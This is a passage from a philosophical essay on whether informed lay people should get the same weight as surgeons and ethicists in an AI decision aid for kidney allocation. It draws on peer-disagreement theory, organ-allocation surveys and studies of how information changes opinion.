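Under the equal weight view, you weigh someone's opinion by how likely you thought she was to be right before you worked through the disputed question, given what you know about the circumstances. If you were 80 percent confident that your friend would be the mistaken one in any disagreement in hot weather, then when you disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 percent confident that she is mistaken. The view covers people you consider better or worse judges than yourself as well as peers, so despite its name, it does not imply that everybody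 should count equally. Anyone who uses it to argue that equal information should mean equal weight therefore has to show that informed lay people and experts are peers.

Having the same information is not enough for that. Elga separates deferring to a person's information from deferring to her judgment, by which he means the way she forms opinions from that information. A weather forecaster may have all the data and be too drunk to use them properly. Or she may be sober and lack a fact that you have, for instance that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. If she puts the chance of rain at 5 percent, you should not simply adopt her figure. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. In symbols, your probability for rain, on learning that her probabilities are *P*′, should be

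*P*′(rain | *X*),

which is her probability for rain given your extra information *X*.

AID does something similar when it predicts what a lay respondent would say if she had the medical facts. But the formula works only for an adviser whose judgment you trust completely. Adding *X* makes up for information the forecaster lacks, but it doesn't correct for impaired judgment, such as when she is drunk.

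Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, likewise traces our errors to limited evidence and to imperfect responses to the evidence we have. In one example, a mother can't understand why her child is not the first violin at school. A friend who has also heard the child play many times thinks much less of his chances. Playing the mother another recording would not help, because she already has plenty of evidence.

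In another example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get shares of $43 and $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. No such record exists for the moral judgments of surgeons and lay people, because nobody can look up who should have received a kidney. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, points out that uncontroversial track records are much easier to find for weather forecasts than for metaphysics. Moral judgment seems closer to metaphysics in this respect.

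The equal-information argument therefore depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof. If builders can't tell whether surgeons or informed lay people are better moral judges, that doesn't show the two groups are equally good. Giving each person equal weight is still a sensible starting point, since the builders have no more reason to favor one group than the other. But they have weaker grounds for it than the two friends at the restaurant do, and fairly modest evidence that one group has greater moral skill could justify unequal weights.

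Whether equally informed people should get equal weight also depends on what else the builders correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight main factors that affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Giving everyone the same facts equalizes evidence and some of the background knowledge. AID also tries to remove bias and confusion. Respondents at home have more time and fewer distractions than a surgeon at 3 a.m., although people who click through a paid survey may not be very attentive.

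The argument for equal weight is stronger for fully corrected judgments than for those that are only informed, because after correction people differ mostly in ability and in virtues such as patience with unwelcome arguments. People can also be peers without matching on every factor, because a strength on one can offset a weakness on another. For example, a lay person who is slower than a surgeon to grasp a complicated case may make up for it by being less attached to the way hospitals have always done things.

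### Good and bad reasoning from the same facts

Kelly rejects the equal weight view. He imagines two people who have the same substantial evidence about some claim. One is 80 percent confident that it is true and the other 20 percent. The second person has judged the evidence correctly, and the first has overestimated it. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50 percent when they learn of each other's opinion. Kelly objects that their shared evidence would then make no difference, and what they should believe would depend only on what they happened to think. He allows that the second person might have to move a little, but finds it implausible that she should move as far as the first.

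In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30 percent confidence, but both people misread it and arrive at 70 and 90. They meet and split the difference at 80. If the equal weight view is right, 80 percent is now the reasonable opinion for both of them, even though neither had a good reason for an opinion anywhere near it.

The same can happen with two survey respondents who have read the same briefing about past drinking. One thinks hard about how far heavy drinking is a choice, and the other clicks on whichever patient sounds nicer. Their answers are not equally good evidence of who should get the kidney, even though they have the same information. A builder who knew how each of them had reached an answer would have a reason to weight the answers differently that was unrelated to whether either was a doctor.

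Builders usually don't know how respondents reached their answers. Kelly accepts that a third party who has no access to the evidence, and who knows only that one of two equally informed people is at 80 percent and the other at 20, can reasonably settle on 50. A builder whose data consist of clicks is in a similar position. She can read the description of the patients, but she has no record of the arguments behind each answer. Kelly's objection is therefore weaker against equal weights inside the aid than against the equal weight view itself. But this defence works partly because the builder has collected so little. If she asked respondents for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues did in their interviews, she would have grounds for treating some answers as better supported than others. She would also have to decide what counts as a good reason, and she might turn to ethicists for that.

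Unlike a third party, the surgeon who uses the aid has the patients' charts and can assess the arguments himself. If Kelly is right and the surgeon has thought the case through well, he need not move halfway towards the aid's answer, though at 3 a.m. he may be a poor judge of how well he has thought it through.

Christensen would challenge him further. He describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and know the same literature. One is 65 percent confident in a diagnosis because it is simpler, and the other is only 35 percent confident in it because a rival diagnosis fits the data slightly better. If the simpler diagnosis is right, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe that treatment while admitting that his colleague's opinion has just as much support as his own. He must either think she has weighed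 the considerations badly or become less confident. The same would apply to a surgeon who learns that most well-informed lay people give more weight to a patient's children than he does.

Becoming less confident doesn't settle what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor can suspend judgment about which of two treatments is better, but withholding both is in effect a choice. Similarly, if the aid reports that informed opinion is evenly split, the kidney still has to go to one of the patients.

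### Opponents who do not see each other as peers

Elga argues that the equal weight view doesn't require you to give up most of your controversial opinions, even though people as clever and well-informed as you reject them. His reason creates a problem for the equal-information argument. He describes two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. She can consider Beth thoughtful and well-informed and still not count her as a peer on abortion.

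Elga argues that Ann could not rate Beth at all if she set aside the related questions as well and asked who is the better judge of the whole cluster. Ann's opinions about which abilities make someone good at ethical reasoning are closely tied to her other ethical and political views, so too little of her outlook would be left to make the comparison.

The builders of an aid have moral opinions too. A builder who values consistency above all may think ethicists are the most reliable judges, while one who values compassion may think more highly of nurses. Neither could defend that ranking without relying on moral assumptions. This makes it equally hard to prove or disprove that experts have better moral judgment than informed lay people.

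Kidney allocation is probably an easier case than abortion. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's preliminary surveys, almost all participants agreed that urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success should affect who gets a kidney, and most surgeons would presumably agree. People who agree on so much can more easily see each other as peers on the remaining questions, such as whether to favour parents. Elga thinks people who see each other as peers should give each other's views significant weight. Whether past drinking should matter may be more like abortion, because people's views about it draw on wider beliefs about blame and free will.

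### Who decides which facts are relevant

The argument assumes that builders can give lay people the relevant facts. This takes more than stating the same facts to everyone in a survey, because respondents interpret them using their own knowledge and experience. A surgeon who reads "five drinks a day" may think about the patient's liver and whether he will take his medication, while a bus driver may think about an uncle who drank. To give them the same information, the builders have to spell out the consequences, for example that the kidney would probably last nine years in one patient and twelve in the other.

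Builders then have to choose which consequences and causes to mention. Figures on how many former heavy drinkers relapse might make respondents less willing to give such a patient a kidney, while figures on how far alcoholism runs in families might make them more willing. Both sets could be accurate, but a builder who supplied only one would push respondents towards an answer even while leaving them better informed.

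Under AID, the respondent has some protection because she has a say over what is relevant, but somebody must still decide which facts to show her. That decision is partly moral. Someone who believes that blame has no place in medicine will regard why a patient drank as a distraction, while someone who believes in personal responsibility will want to know. If surgeons write the briefing, they gain influence that does not appear in the per-person weights.

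People also differ in which facts would change their minds. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss cancer patients who join early drug trials and tend to have unrealistic hopes of being cured or helped. Some might withdraw if they understood the odds, while others might want to take part however low the odds were. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open how many patients are in each group. Builders of a kidney aid would have to find out which facts matter to which respondents, since they can't tell from the facts alone.

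A partial solution is to check the list of facts with new participants, as AID does with features of patients. Builders could let surgeons, patients and people with opposing views on drinking nominate facts, and include every fact that any group considers important. Domain experts would check the facts for accuracy but could not exclude any as irrelevant.

Such a briefing might be very long, and long descriptions can cause the confusion that AID is supposed to remove. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also think most people do not understand probabilities well, though they hope careful training would help. A respondent who reads that a kidney has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years, but does not understand the figure, is less well informed than the surgeon who supplied it.

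Predicting informed judgments avoids the long briefing, but predictors may be tempted to assume that others would agree with them if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea of predicting informed judgments from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice. Marshall wrote in 1976 that Americans were largely unaware of facts critical to judging the death penalty, and that better-informed people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think a study published that year confirmed his prediction. But Marshall himself opposed the death penalty. Similarly, a surgeon might well expect an informed public to agree with surgeons. Builders should test such predictions on people who have received the information.

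Some of the relevant facts don't exist yet, so a builder who surveys people today can't include them in a briefing. In Sinnott-Armstrong's example from the Templeton World Charity Foundation interview, North Carolinians might discover after some years that counting a criminal record against kidney patients introduces racial bias, and Californians might discover that ignoring it gives kidneys to murderers while people who had contributed a great deal to their communities die waiting.

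### Experience that is hard to pass on

Readers can learn from a briefing that dialysis usually takes about four hours, three times a week, but they may not learn what years of this are like. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mention the worry that an AI can't know what it is like to be a patient "with kidney disease fighting to stay alive", and that making life-and-death decisions may require this sensitivity. Their answer is to build human concerns into the AI by learning from people, but most people in a general survey have never been on dialysis either.

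A surgeon who has done hundreds of transplants may also sense which patients will keep up with their medication but be unable to explain how she knows. It seems that builders can't give lay people knowledge that she can't put into words, so the argument fails for that part of what she knows.

For predictions, the problem is smaller than it looks, because the surgeon can report her hunch as a number, such as a 70 percent chance that the patient will take his drugs. Respondents can use that number without having her experience, just as people use weather forecasts without having studied meteorology. A hospital can also check how accurate her hunches are by comparing them with what happens later, which it can't do with moral judgments.

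Knowing what dialysis is like is harder to replace with a number, because it may mainly affect how much a person thinks another year of dialysis matters. Films and conversations with patients could convey some of it. Anything they fail to convey is relevant information that only some people have, so by the argument's own reasoning the people who have it should get extra weight. Many of them would be patients, who are mostly lay people but know more about what dialysis is like than most surgeons do. The limits of briefings therefore don't justify giving experts more weight in general.

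Experience can also distort judgment. A surgeon who has watched a transplanted kidney fail in a patient who went back to drinking may judge the next drinker too harshly. A patient on the waiting list stands to gain from some rules and lose from others. Former dialysis patients with working transplants might be the best people to ask, since they remember dialysis and are not competing for a kidney, although some will eventually need another.

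## Whether better information would close the gap

The equal-information argument assumes that experts' moral judgments deserve extra weight only because experts know more. If knowledge also explains why experts and the public disagree, lay people should move towards the experts' views as they learn the facts. Surveys have measured how much the two groups disagree, and a few experiments have measured what people think after they learn more.

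### Four livers for eight patients

Neuberger, Adams and colleagues (1998), in *Assessing priorities for allocation of donor liver grafts*, surveyed three British groups in spring 1997: 1,000 members of the public, 200 family doctors and 100 gastroenterologists (specialists in gut and liver disease). Of the gastroenterologists, 78 returned usable answers. Respondents read eight short case histories based on real patients and chose four people to receive a liver. The candidates included a nine-month-old boy, a 68-year-old woman caring for her 92-year-old father, a man serving a long sentence for grievous bodily harm, and a garage owner with two young children who had drunk heavily since he was 18.

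All three groups gave the prisoner and the garage owner low priority. The public ranked the eight patients much as the family doctors did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was 0.76 between family doctors and specialists, but only 0.48 between the public and specialists. With eight patients, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so these figures are a rough guide to how far the public and the specialists differed.

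Respondents also picked four of seven possible criteria for choosing among patients already on the waiting list. Each group's three most popular criteria were:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Age (priority for under-fives) | Outcome of the transplant | Time on the waiting list |
| Family doctors | Outcome | Age | Likely return to work or family care |
| Gastroenterologists | Outcome | Likely return to work or family care | Liver disease unrelated to alcohol |

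Little of the gap seems to come from disagreement about facts. The researchers told respondents that every patient would have a good chance of at least ten more years of normal life after a transplant, unless the case history gave a different outlook. The garage owner's history did not, so anyone who believed the description had no reason to expect a worse result for him. All three groups still ranked him low. Some respondents may have doubted the description, but the specialists had the least reason to. Neuberger and colleagues cite evidence that patients with alcoholic liver disease survive about as long after a transplant as patients with other kinds of cirrhosis. Yet the specialists were the only group with alcohol among their top three criteria. Teaching the public what these specialists knew would probably not have made people more lenient towards drinkers.

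Doctors with similar medical knowledge also disagree with each other. Everett and colleagues gave Norwegian and British doctors a choice between a patient with alcoholic liver disease and one whose liver disease had another cause. In Norway, 1 percent chose the patient with alcoholic liver disease and 50 percent chose the other. In Britain, the figures were 4 and 37 percent. It is hard to think of a medical fact known to Norwegian doctors but not to British ones that would explain the difference.

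Neuberger and colleagues describe the public as choosing on "a more emotional basis". That seems unfair, because giving priority to small children can be a considered view about who has had the least chance to live. The specialists' preference for patients who would return to work isn't a medical finding either, and the American Medical Association's guidelines at the time ruled out choosing patients by their contribution to society. Within the public, the researchers found no significant difference between people with different educational qualifications. Schooling is a poor measure of what someone knows about transplants, but if general knowledge made people more likely to share the specialists' view, some sign of that might have appeared among 1,000 people.

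### Kidneys in Switzerland

In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked 1,267 people in German-speaking Switzerland to imagine 100 kidneys and 500 patients who needed one. Respondents rated nine ways of choosing the recipients on a scale from totally unjust to totally just. Among lay people, 83.8 percent called "sickest first" fair, the highest share for any method, and 69.5 percent said the same of the waiting list, which came second. Among general practitioners, 79.7 percent thought it fair to favour those likely to survive longest with the new organ, and 74.5 percent approved of "sickest first", but they were divided on the waiting list.

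The largest differences concerned prognosis. After allowing for age, sex, religion, politics and health, the odds of a general practitioner calling it a fair criterion were 3.35 times those of a lay person. Krütli and colleagues suggest that medical knowledge may best explain this, because estimating a patient's chances of survival requires it. But respondents only had to say whether those chances should count, which doesn't require the ability to estimate them. Medical students have much less clinical experience than general practitioners, yet they were at least as likely to call prognosis fair, with odds 5.77 times those of lay people. Perhaps medical training teaches people to care about prognosis as well as to estimate it.

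Information might do more to change opinions about waiting lists, which some ethicists reject because the lists favour well-off patients and are open to corruption. A lay person who likes waiting lists because they treat everyone equally could well change her mind, while still valuing equal treatment, after learning that some people can get to the front unfairly.

General practitioners did not differ significantly from lay people on whether kidneys should go first to patients who did not cause their own illness. Political views mattered more, with each step to the right on the political scale raising a respondent's odds of calling this rule fair by 13 percent.

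*Benefit in liver transplantation* surveyed 502 people and found that medical staff, medical students and non-medical university staff and students all tended to favour the patients who would benefit most. Only patients who had received a liver or were waiting for one favoured the sickest. These patients knew more than most people about liver disease, but they also had a personal stake. Neuberger and colleagues mention an American study in which 380 prospective jurors learned the prognosis of different groups of patients and distributed livers among them. Prognosis mattered to the jurors, but few would allocate livers by survival alone. Since they had been told the prognosis, not knowing it can't explain why they disagreed with doctors.

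### Bioethicists and the American public

These surveys compared the public with doctors. For ethicists, the best comparison is the Views in Bioethics Survey by Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024). They contacted 1,713 people who had spoken at the main American bioethics conference or worked in a bioethics training programme, and 824 of them (48 percent) completed it. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, summarises how their answers compare with those of the American public:

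| Issue | Bioethicists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for organs | 15% think it permissible | About half support it |
| Abortion | 87% think it permissible | 7% find it morally acceptable always, 24% in most cases |
| Clinicians helping patients to end their lives | 59% think it permissible | About half think it permissible |
| Age, when lives are at risk | Most would prevent deaths regardless of age | Most favour younger patients for ventilators or vaccines |

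The surveys used different wording, so small gaps mean little. The gaps on organ payments and abortion are too big for wording alone to explain. The gap on age may be smaller than it looks. Pierson suspects that bioethicists who found it hard to choose between a one-year-old and a ten-year-old answered "equally important" when they were unsure.

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the disagreement about age, since everyone knows that a 20-year-old usually has more years left than an 80-year-old. Abortion is a better test, because bioethicists may know more than the public about fetal development and the philosophical arguments, but they still disagree with one another. In a separate survey of 200 bioethics scholars, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, found that 60.5 percent of theists and 10 percent of atheists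 disagreed that abortion is permissible. On voluntary euthanasia, 75 percent of theists and 3.7 percent of atheists disagreed. These scholars publish in or edit for the same journals, so they presumably know much the same arguments. If the public is more religious than bioethicists are, part of the gap between them would remain even if the public knew everything bioethicists know.

A different sample of ethicists might also narrow the gap. In a commentary on Pierson and colleagues' survey, Bernard Lo (2024) notes that only 1,749 people met its entry criteria, while American hospitals have about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants. Many who work for religious hospitals or universities were not eligible, and Lo thinks the results probably underestimate strong opposition to abortion and assisted dying. A decision aid built on this survey would reflect the views of ethicists who teach or speak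 at conferences rather than ethicists as a whole.

Researchers have come close to a direct test of how facts affect views on paying organ donors. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, gave 2,666 American residents the same long description of kidney failure, the risks of donating, the shortage of kidneys and the ban on paying donors. Each person then considered one scheme that would pay donors either $30,000 or $100,000, and said whether it would be better than the present system under five assumptions about how many more transplants it would allow. The researchers stipulated these increases, so respondents had no need to argue about them.

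Fifty-seven percent of respondents supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 percent supported it if it met the whole demand for kidneys. About 18 percent switched from opposing payment to supporting it once it produced enough extra transplants. But 21 percent opposed it and 46 percent supported it however many transplants it produced, so the number made no difference to whether two thirds of people supported payment. Support fell by about 15 points when the patient, rather than a public agency, would pay, mainly because respondents thought this would be unfair to patients.

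Elias and colleagues had no comparison group without the briefing, so they could not measure how much the briefing changed opinions. Even after the briefing, the public was not near the bioethicists' 15 percent. Defenders of the equal-information argument could reply that bioethicists know other things, such as how payment might pressure poor people into donating. They would then need to show that telling people these things shifts opinion by about 40 points.

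### The Marshall hypothesis

Capital punishment is the moral question on which researchers have most often tested the effect of information. In 2017, 55 percent of American adults favoured it for murder, while 85.5 percent of the scholars surveyed by Räsänen and colleagues, some of whom probably live outside the United States, rejected it. Thurgood Marshall predicted that informed Americans would reject it, a claim known as the *Marshall hypothesis*.

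Marshall made the prediction in 1972 in *Furman v. Georgia*, when the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty laws then in force. Many states soon passed new ones, which suggested that the public wanted the penalty. Four years later, in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, Marshall addressed the suggestion that the new laws had undercut his conclusion. His appeal to informed opinion allowed him to set aside what voters and legislators had just done. A builder who corrects lay judgments also sets aside people's stated views, though on a smaller scale, and so needs good evidence that the correction is right.

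The criminologist John Cochran divides Marshall's view into three claims: people who know more about the death penalty support it less, learning about it turns people against it, and learning about it has no effect on those who support it as retribution, meaning that they think murderers deserve to die. Thomas (1977), in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, contrasts this retributive justification with the utilitarian one, that executions deter crime. Proof that executions deter nobody would undermine only the utilitarian justification. When Gallup asked supporters for their reasons in 2003, 37 percent mentioned retribution and 11 percent deterrence.

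Vidmar and Sarat (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, tested the hypothesis on adults in Amherst, Massachusetts. One group read an essay about the death penalty's practical effects, such as whether it deters murder, another read about what happens in an execution, a third read both, and a comparison group read neither. Support fell among those who read about the practical effects, and people with strongly retributive views changed less. This supports Marshall on the direction of change. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg go too far when they say the study "confirmed" the hypothesis, because one reading session in a college town cannot establish what an informed American public would think.

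Robert Bohm and his colleagues studied people who received far more information. They compared university students taking a whole course on the death penalty with students in other courses. By the end of term, those who took the course supported the penalty less. But when the researchers contacted former students two to three years later, their opinions had moved most of the way back. Cochran and Mitchell Chamlin later ran a similar comparison and also found that students learned more and became less supportive during the course. They measured students only during the term, so they could not tell whether the change lasted.

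Students who sign up for a course on the death penalty may be unusually open to changing their minds, and some may tell a teacher what they think the teacher wants to hear. Their later return to earlier opinions is harder to interpret. If they had forgotten the facts, their opinions were uninformed again and a builder could reasonably prefer the ones from the end of term, but if they still remembered the facts, the old view was their informed one. Builders who want corrected judgments should therefore retest people's knowledge each time they ask for their opinions again. Some of the changes may also be ordinary instability in people's answers.

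Showing that information reduces support is also easier than showing that an informed majority would be opposed. If a course lowered support for the death penalty from 80 to 60 percent, it would have the effect Marshall predicted, but most people would still be in favor. Miske (2019) points out that many Americans have misconceptions about the death penalty, for instance that it deters crime, but that some people's support might not depend on statistics. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, cite Bohm's argument that it matters whether these people want revenge or believe in just deserts. Marshall thought the Constitution did not allow the state to execute people purely for vengeance, so he had a legal reason to disregard supporters whose minds information would not change. A hospital has no such reason to disregard lay people who still blame past drinkers after reading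 the medical evidence.

### Estimating informed opinion

Few builders of decision aids can send their respondents on a course. Political scientists have a cheaper way to estimate the effect of better information, from existing survey answers. The survey records each person's opinion, their answers to factual questions, and their background, such as age, income and religion. Researchers fit a model that predicts opinion from knowledge and background. They then set everyone's knowledge to the highest level, leave their backgrounds unchanged, and average the predicted opinions.

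In a simple version, *x* is a person's background and *k* is her knowledge, from 0 to 1. The chance that she says yes is

*F*(*a* + *bx* + *k*(*c* + *dx*)),

where *F* turns any score into a probability, and the survey data determine *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The term *dx* allows the same knowledge to affect different people differently. A religious person and an atheist might draw opposite conclusions from the same facts about a disease. Setting *k* to 1 gives

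*F*(*a* + *c* + (*b* + *d*)*x*),

and the average of this over everyone in the survey is the estimate of informed opinion.

Larry Bartels applied a method like this to six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that a typical voter's chance of supporting a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did about five points better than they would have among fully informed voters. Scott Althaus used the approach for policy opinions and found that, on some questions, full information would have changed which side had a majority. When a moral decision aid learns from thousands of lay people, their mistakes may not cancel out either, because many of those people may lack the same fact.

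### Past drinking with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital asks whether past heavy drinking should count against a kidney patient. Thirty percent of lay respondents are well informed about transplants and alcoholism. Of these, 45 percent would penalise past drinking, compared with 60 percent of the less informed. Among doctors, 30 percent would. The raw lay figure is

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5 percent,

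which is 25.5 points above the doctors' figure. If the less informed would answer like the well informed once they knew as much, the corrected lay figure is 45 percent. Information then closes 10.5 of the 25.5 points, or about two fifths of the gap, and leaves 15.

The correction matters more to the aid than this suggests because it reverses the lay majority. With the raw figures, the aid would penalise past drinking unless doctors as a group had more than about 22 percent of the total weight. After the correction, most doctors and most lay people oppose the penalty, so the aid would not apply it however the builders divided the weight. Better information can therefore settle a practical dispute about weights even if the two groups still differ.

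The doctors in this example are more lenient than the public, but the liver surveys suggest that real doctors might not be. The remaining 15 points also may not come from values alone, since doctors may know things that even the best-informed lay people don't. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* shows how a builder could investigate further. It reports a survey of 172 lay people with separate questions about past and future drinking. Most thought that lower alcohol use in either period should give a patient priority for a liver. A builder could tell respondents that neither patient will drink again and see who still chooses the one who drank less in the past. If past drinking matters only as a sign of future drinking, it should no longer affect their choice.

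### Well-informed people differ in other ways

The estimate of 45 percent assumes that knowledge is the only relevant difference between well-informed people and everyone else. But they may also have more schooling or different politics. Suppose that 52 percent of the public leans left and 48 percent leans right, and that left-leaning people are both better informed and less inclined to blame drinkers. In a survey of 1,000 lay people, the answers might be:

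| | Less informed | Would penalise | Well informed | Would penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 280 people | 45% | 240 people | 40% |
| Right-leaning | 420 people | 70% | 60 people | 65% |
| All | 700 people | 60% | 300 people | 45% |

The bottom row is the same as before. Within each political group, though, knowledge lowers the share who would penalise drinking by only 5 points. Most of the 15-point difference arises because four fifths of the well-informed people lean left. If everyone became well informed and kept their politics, the lay figure would be

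0.52 × 40 + 0.48 × 65 = 52 percent.

Information now closes only 3.5 points of the 25.5-point gap. A majority of the public still favours the penalty, and the doctors need about 9 percent of the weight to overrule that majority. The builder who compared well-informed people with everyone else had attributed a political difference to knowledge.

The better estimate depends heavily on the 60 well-informed people who lean right, because they represent all 480 people on that side. With so few of them, the margin of error on the 52 percent is roughly 6.6 points either way, so the builder cannot tell from the survey whether an informed public would be for or against the penalty. The builder needs to find more well-informed people who lean right, since asking the right-leaning respondents more questions would not help much.

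The model also can't adjust for anything the survey didn't measure. People may know about transplants because a brother is on dialysis, which may also have shaped their moral views. Moral views may also affect what people learn. Someone who already sympathises with alcoholics may read more about addiction, and a model that doesn't account for this would treat the sympathy as an effect of the reading.

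An experiment avoids these problems. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposal to vary the amount of information would allow builders to choose at random who gets a briefing with extra information. The people who receive it will on average resemble those who don't, so any later difference in their answers is an effect of the briefing. But a briefing is usually short. Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025), in *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, used a two-minute video with five basic facts, then tested whether people understood brain death before asking for their views. The test is useful because it shows how many people are actually informed. However, builders should not simply discard everyone who fails, because those who pass may differ in schooling or patience, and builders would again be comparing different kinds of people.

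### Acting on the estimate

The philosopher Jason Brennan proposes using estimates of this kind to govern a country. Citizens would vote, take a short test of political knowledge and give details of their background. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had scored perfectly, and the government would carry out that choice. The model is supposed to estimate what members of a low-scoring group would want if they were better informed, and Brennan doesn't think the group's votes should count for less because of its scores.

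This is close to what AID does for a hospital, and it has the same weaknesses on a larger scale. If most well-informed people in a poor neighbourhood are unusual for that neighbourhood, the model will assign their opinions to their neighbours. The people whose answers it changes can't easily object, since they can't compare the estimate with an opinion they have never held. Whoever writes the knowledge test can also influence the result. Brennan has suggested giving that job to randomly chosen citizens, which would keep officials from favouring their own side but wouldn't guarantee good questions.

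An adviser needs less precision than a government, which has to either pass a law or drop it. If the aid estimates informed lay support for patient A at between 45 and 59 percent, a surgeon can take that as a sign that the public would be divided.

### Informing real people

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll*, which measures with real people what Bartels and Althaus estimated with a model. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to meet for a day or a weekend. Participants receive briefing papers that advocates on different sides have checked. They discuss the subject in small groups with a moderator, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. In a series of these polls for Texas electricity companies in the 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than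 four fifths.

Participants in a deliberative poll can say what they think after learning more, so nobody has to predict it. They can also ask for facts that the organisers left out. Gregg wants bioethicists to be guided by public opinion only if it has been through a similar process, including exposure to scientific knowledge, arguments between experts and "vigorous discussion". He warns that a few confident people can dominate such discussions. He would still make public input secondary to expert knowledge, partly because he thinks bioethicists are more objective and better trained to balance competing values. A deliberative poll that equalised information would not test those claims about ability.

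A poll like this also changes several things at once, so if participants become more lenient towards past drinkers, they may have learned about alcoholism, heard a persuasive argument, or met someone in their group who had stopped drinking. The cause may not matter to a hospital that only wants a well-considered lay view, but it does matter to anyone testing whether information explains the gap with doctors. Organisers could separate the effects by giving one random group only the briefing papers and another both the papers and the discussion. They could also invite doctors and record whether the doctors' views move towards the public's.

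What the briefing includes still affects people's answers. Neuberger and colleagues report that up to 80 percent of patients who receive transplants for alcoholic liver disease return to some drinking, but that this seldom damages the new liver. Respondents who read only the first finding would probably become harsher, and those who read only the second would probably become more lenient.

Builders can measure how much their choice of facts matters by giving different accurate briefings to random groups of lay people. Suppose that between 40 and 54 percent would penalise past drinking, depending on the briefing. There would be no good reason to treat any one of these figures as the public's informed opinion, so the aid should show the whole range. The doctors' 30 percent would fall below that range, which would be fairly good evidence that the disagreement does not depend on which of these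 facts the builders chose.

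## What experts may have besides information

Suppose a hospital briefs lay people thoroughly on past drinking and kidney transplants, and they still disagree with its surgeons and ethicists. The experts might still deserve extra weight if they are better at getting from the facts to a moral judgment. They may argue more carefully, hold more consistent views, understand better why an act is wrong, or have thought about the question longer. They may also have learned things in practice that no briefing contains. If any of these makes experts more reliable, the equal-information argument rests on a false premise, that their only advantage is factual.

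### Singer's case for moral experts

Many philosophers once denied having any such advantage. Peter Singer (2024) recalled in a lecture at Oxford that when he arrived there in 1969, most leading moral philosophers thought it a mistake to look to their subject for guidance. One of them, C. D. Broad, had written that moral philosophers "have no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. Broad's claim resembles the equal-information argument, but he used it to keep philosophers out of practical questions altogether.

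Singer (1972) argued in *Moral Experts* that moral thinking takes more than information. Someone who wonders whether to eat meat needs facts about how farms treat animals and how a vegetarian diet affects health. A briefing could supply these facts, but she must still work out which are relevant, combine them with her basic moral views, and make sure that her liking for meat doesn't bias the result. Singer thought that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, would reach a soundly based conclusion more often than a person who lacks all three.

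Singer was also answering Gilbert Ryle, who held that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it, so that an honest man isn't an expert in anything. Singer agreed that honesty is often simple. But if a wealthy man overpays you, caring about both honesty and charity doesn't settle whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief. Kidney allocation is hard in the same way, because most people care about need, fairness and good results, and the patients who rank highest on one of these often rank lower on another.

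Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, imagines an average person who is deciding how much to give to charity and knows as much about charities as any moral philosopher. He then gives her the philosophers' other advantages one at a time. First she gets some of her best hours each week to think about the question. When her own ideas run out, she gets access to what others have written about it and the skill to assess their arguments. Finally, she presents her view to people with the same training and revises it until it withstands their objections. Lohmar thinks each step should make her noticeably more reliable, and concludes that moral philosophers, who have taken all of these steps, are more reliable than the average person.

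This is a good reason to doubt that equal information makes people equally reliable. Most of us trust our own judgment more after a week's thought than after a minute's, and it would be odd not to judge other people the same way. But philosophers have this advantage only on questions they have studied. An ethicist who has spent ten years on euthanasia may have given past drinking no more thought than a bus driver has. A hospital could also offer lay people some of what Lohmar describes, for instance through a deliberative poll.

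Experts may also have an advantage in practical experience. In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) borrow the idea of tacit knowledge from sociology. People use this knowledge without being able to spell it out, as when they ride a bicycle in traffic. They think moral expertise is mainly the ability to exercise judgment, which people acquire by living among others and making decisions. On this view, nearly everyone has some moral expertise, and philosophers are specialists within a very large community of experts. A transplant nurse who has helped hundreds of families through bad news might be another kind of specialist. Neither would have the exclusive authority people often associate with the word "expert".

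### Archard's objections and Gordon's reply

The philosopher David Archard thinks moral philosophers are not the kind of experts others should defer to. His main reason is that they build their theories on common-sense morality, the maxims people already know and use every day. If a theory implied that surgeons may kill one healthy patient to save five others, most philosophers would count that against it. They therefore seem to rely on the same moral knowledge as everyone else.

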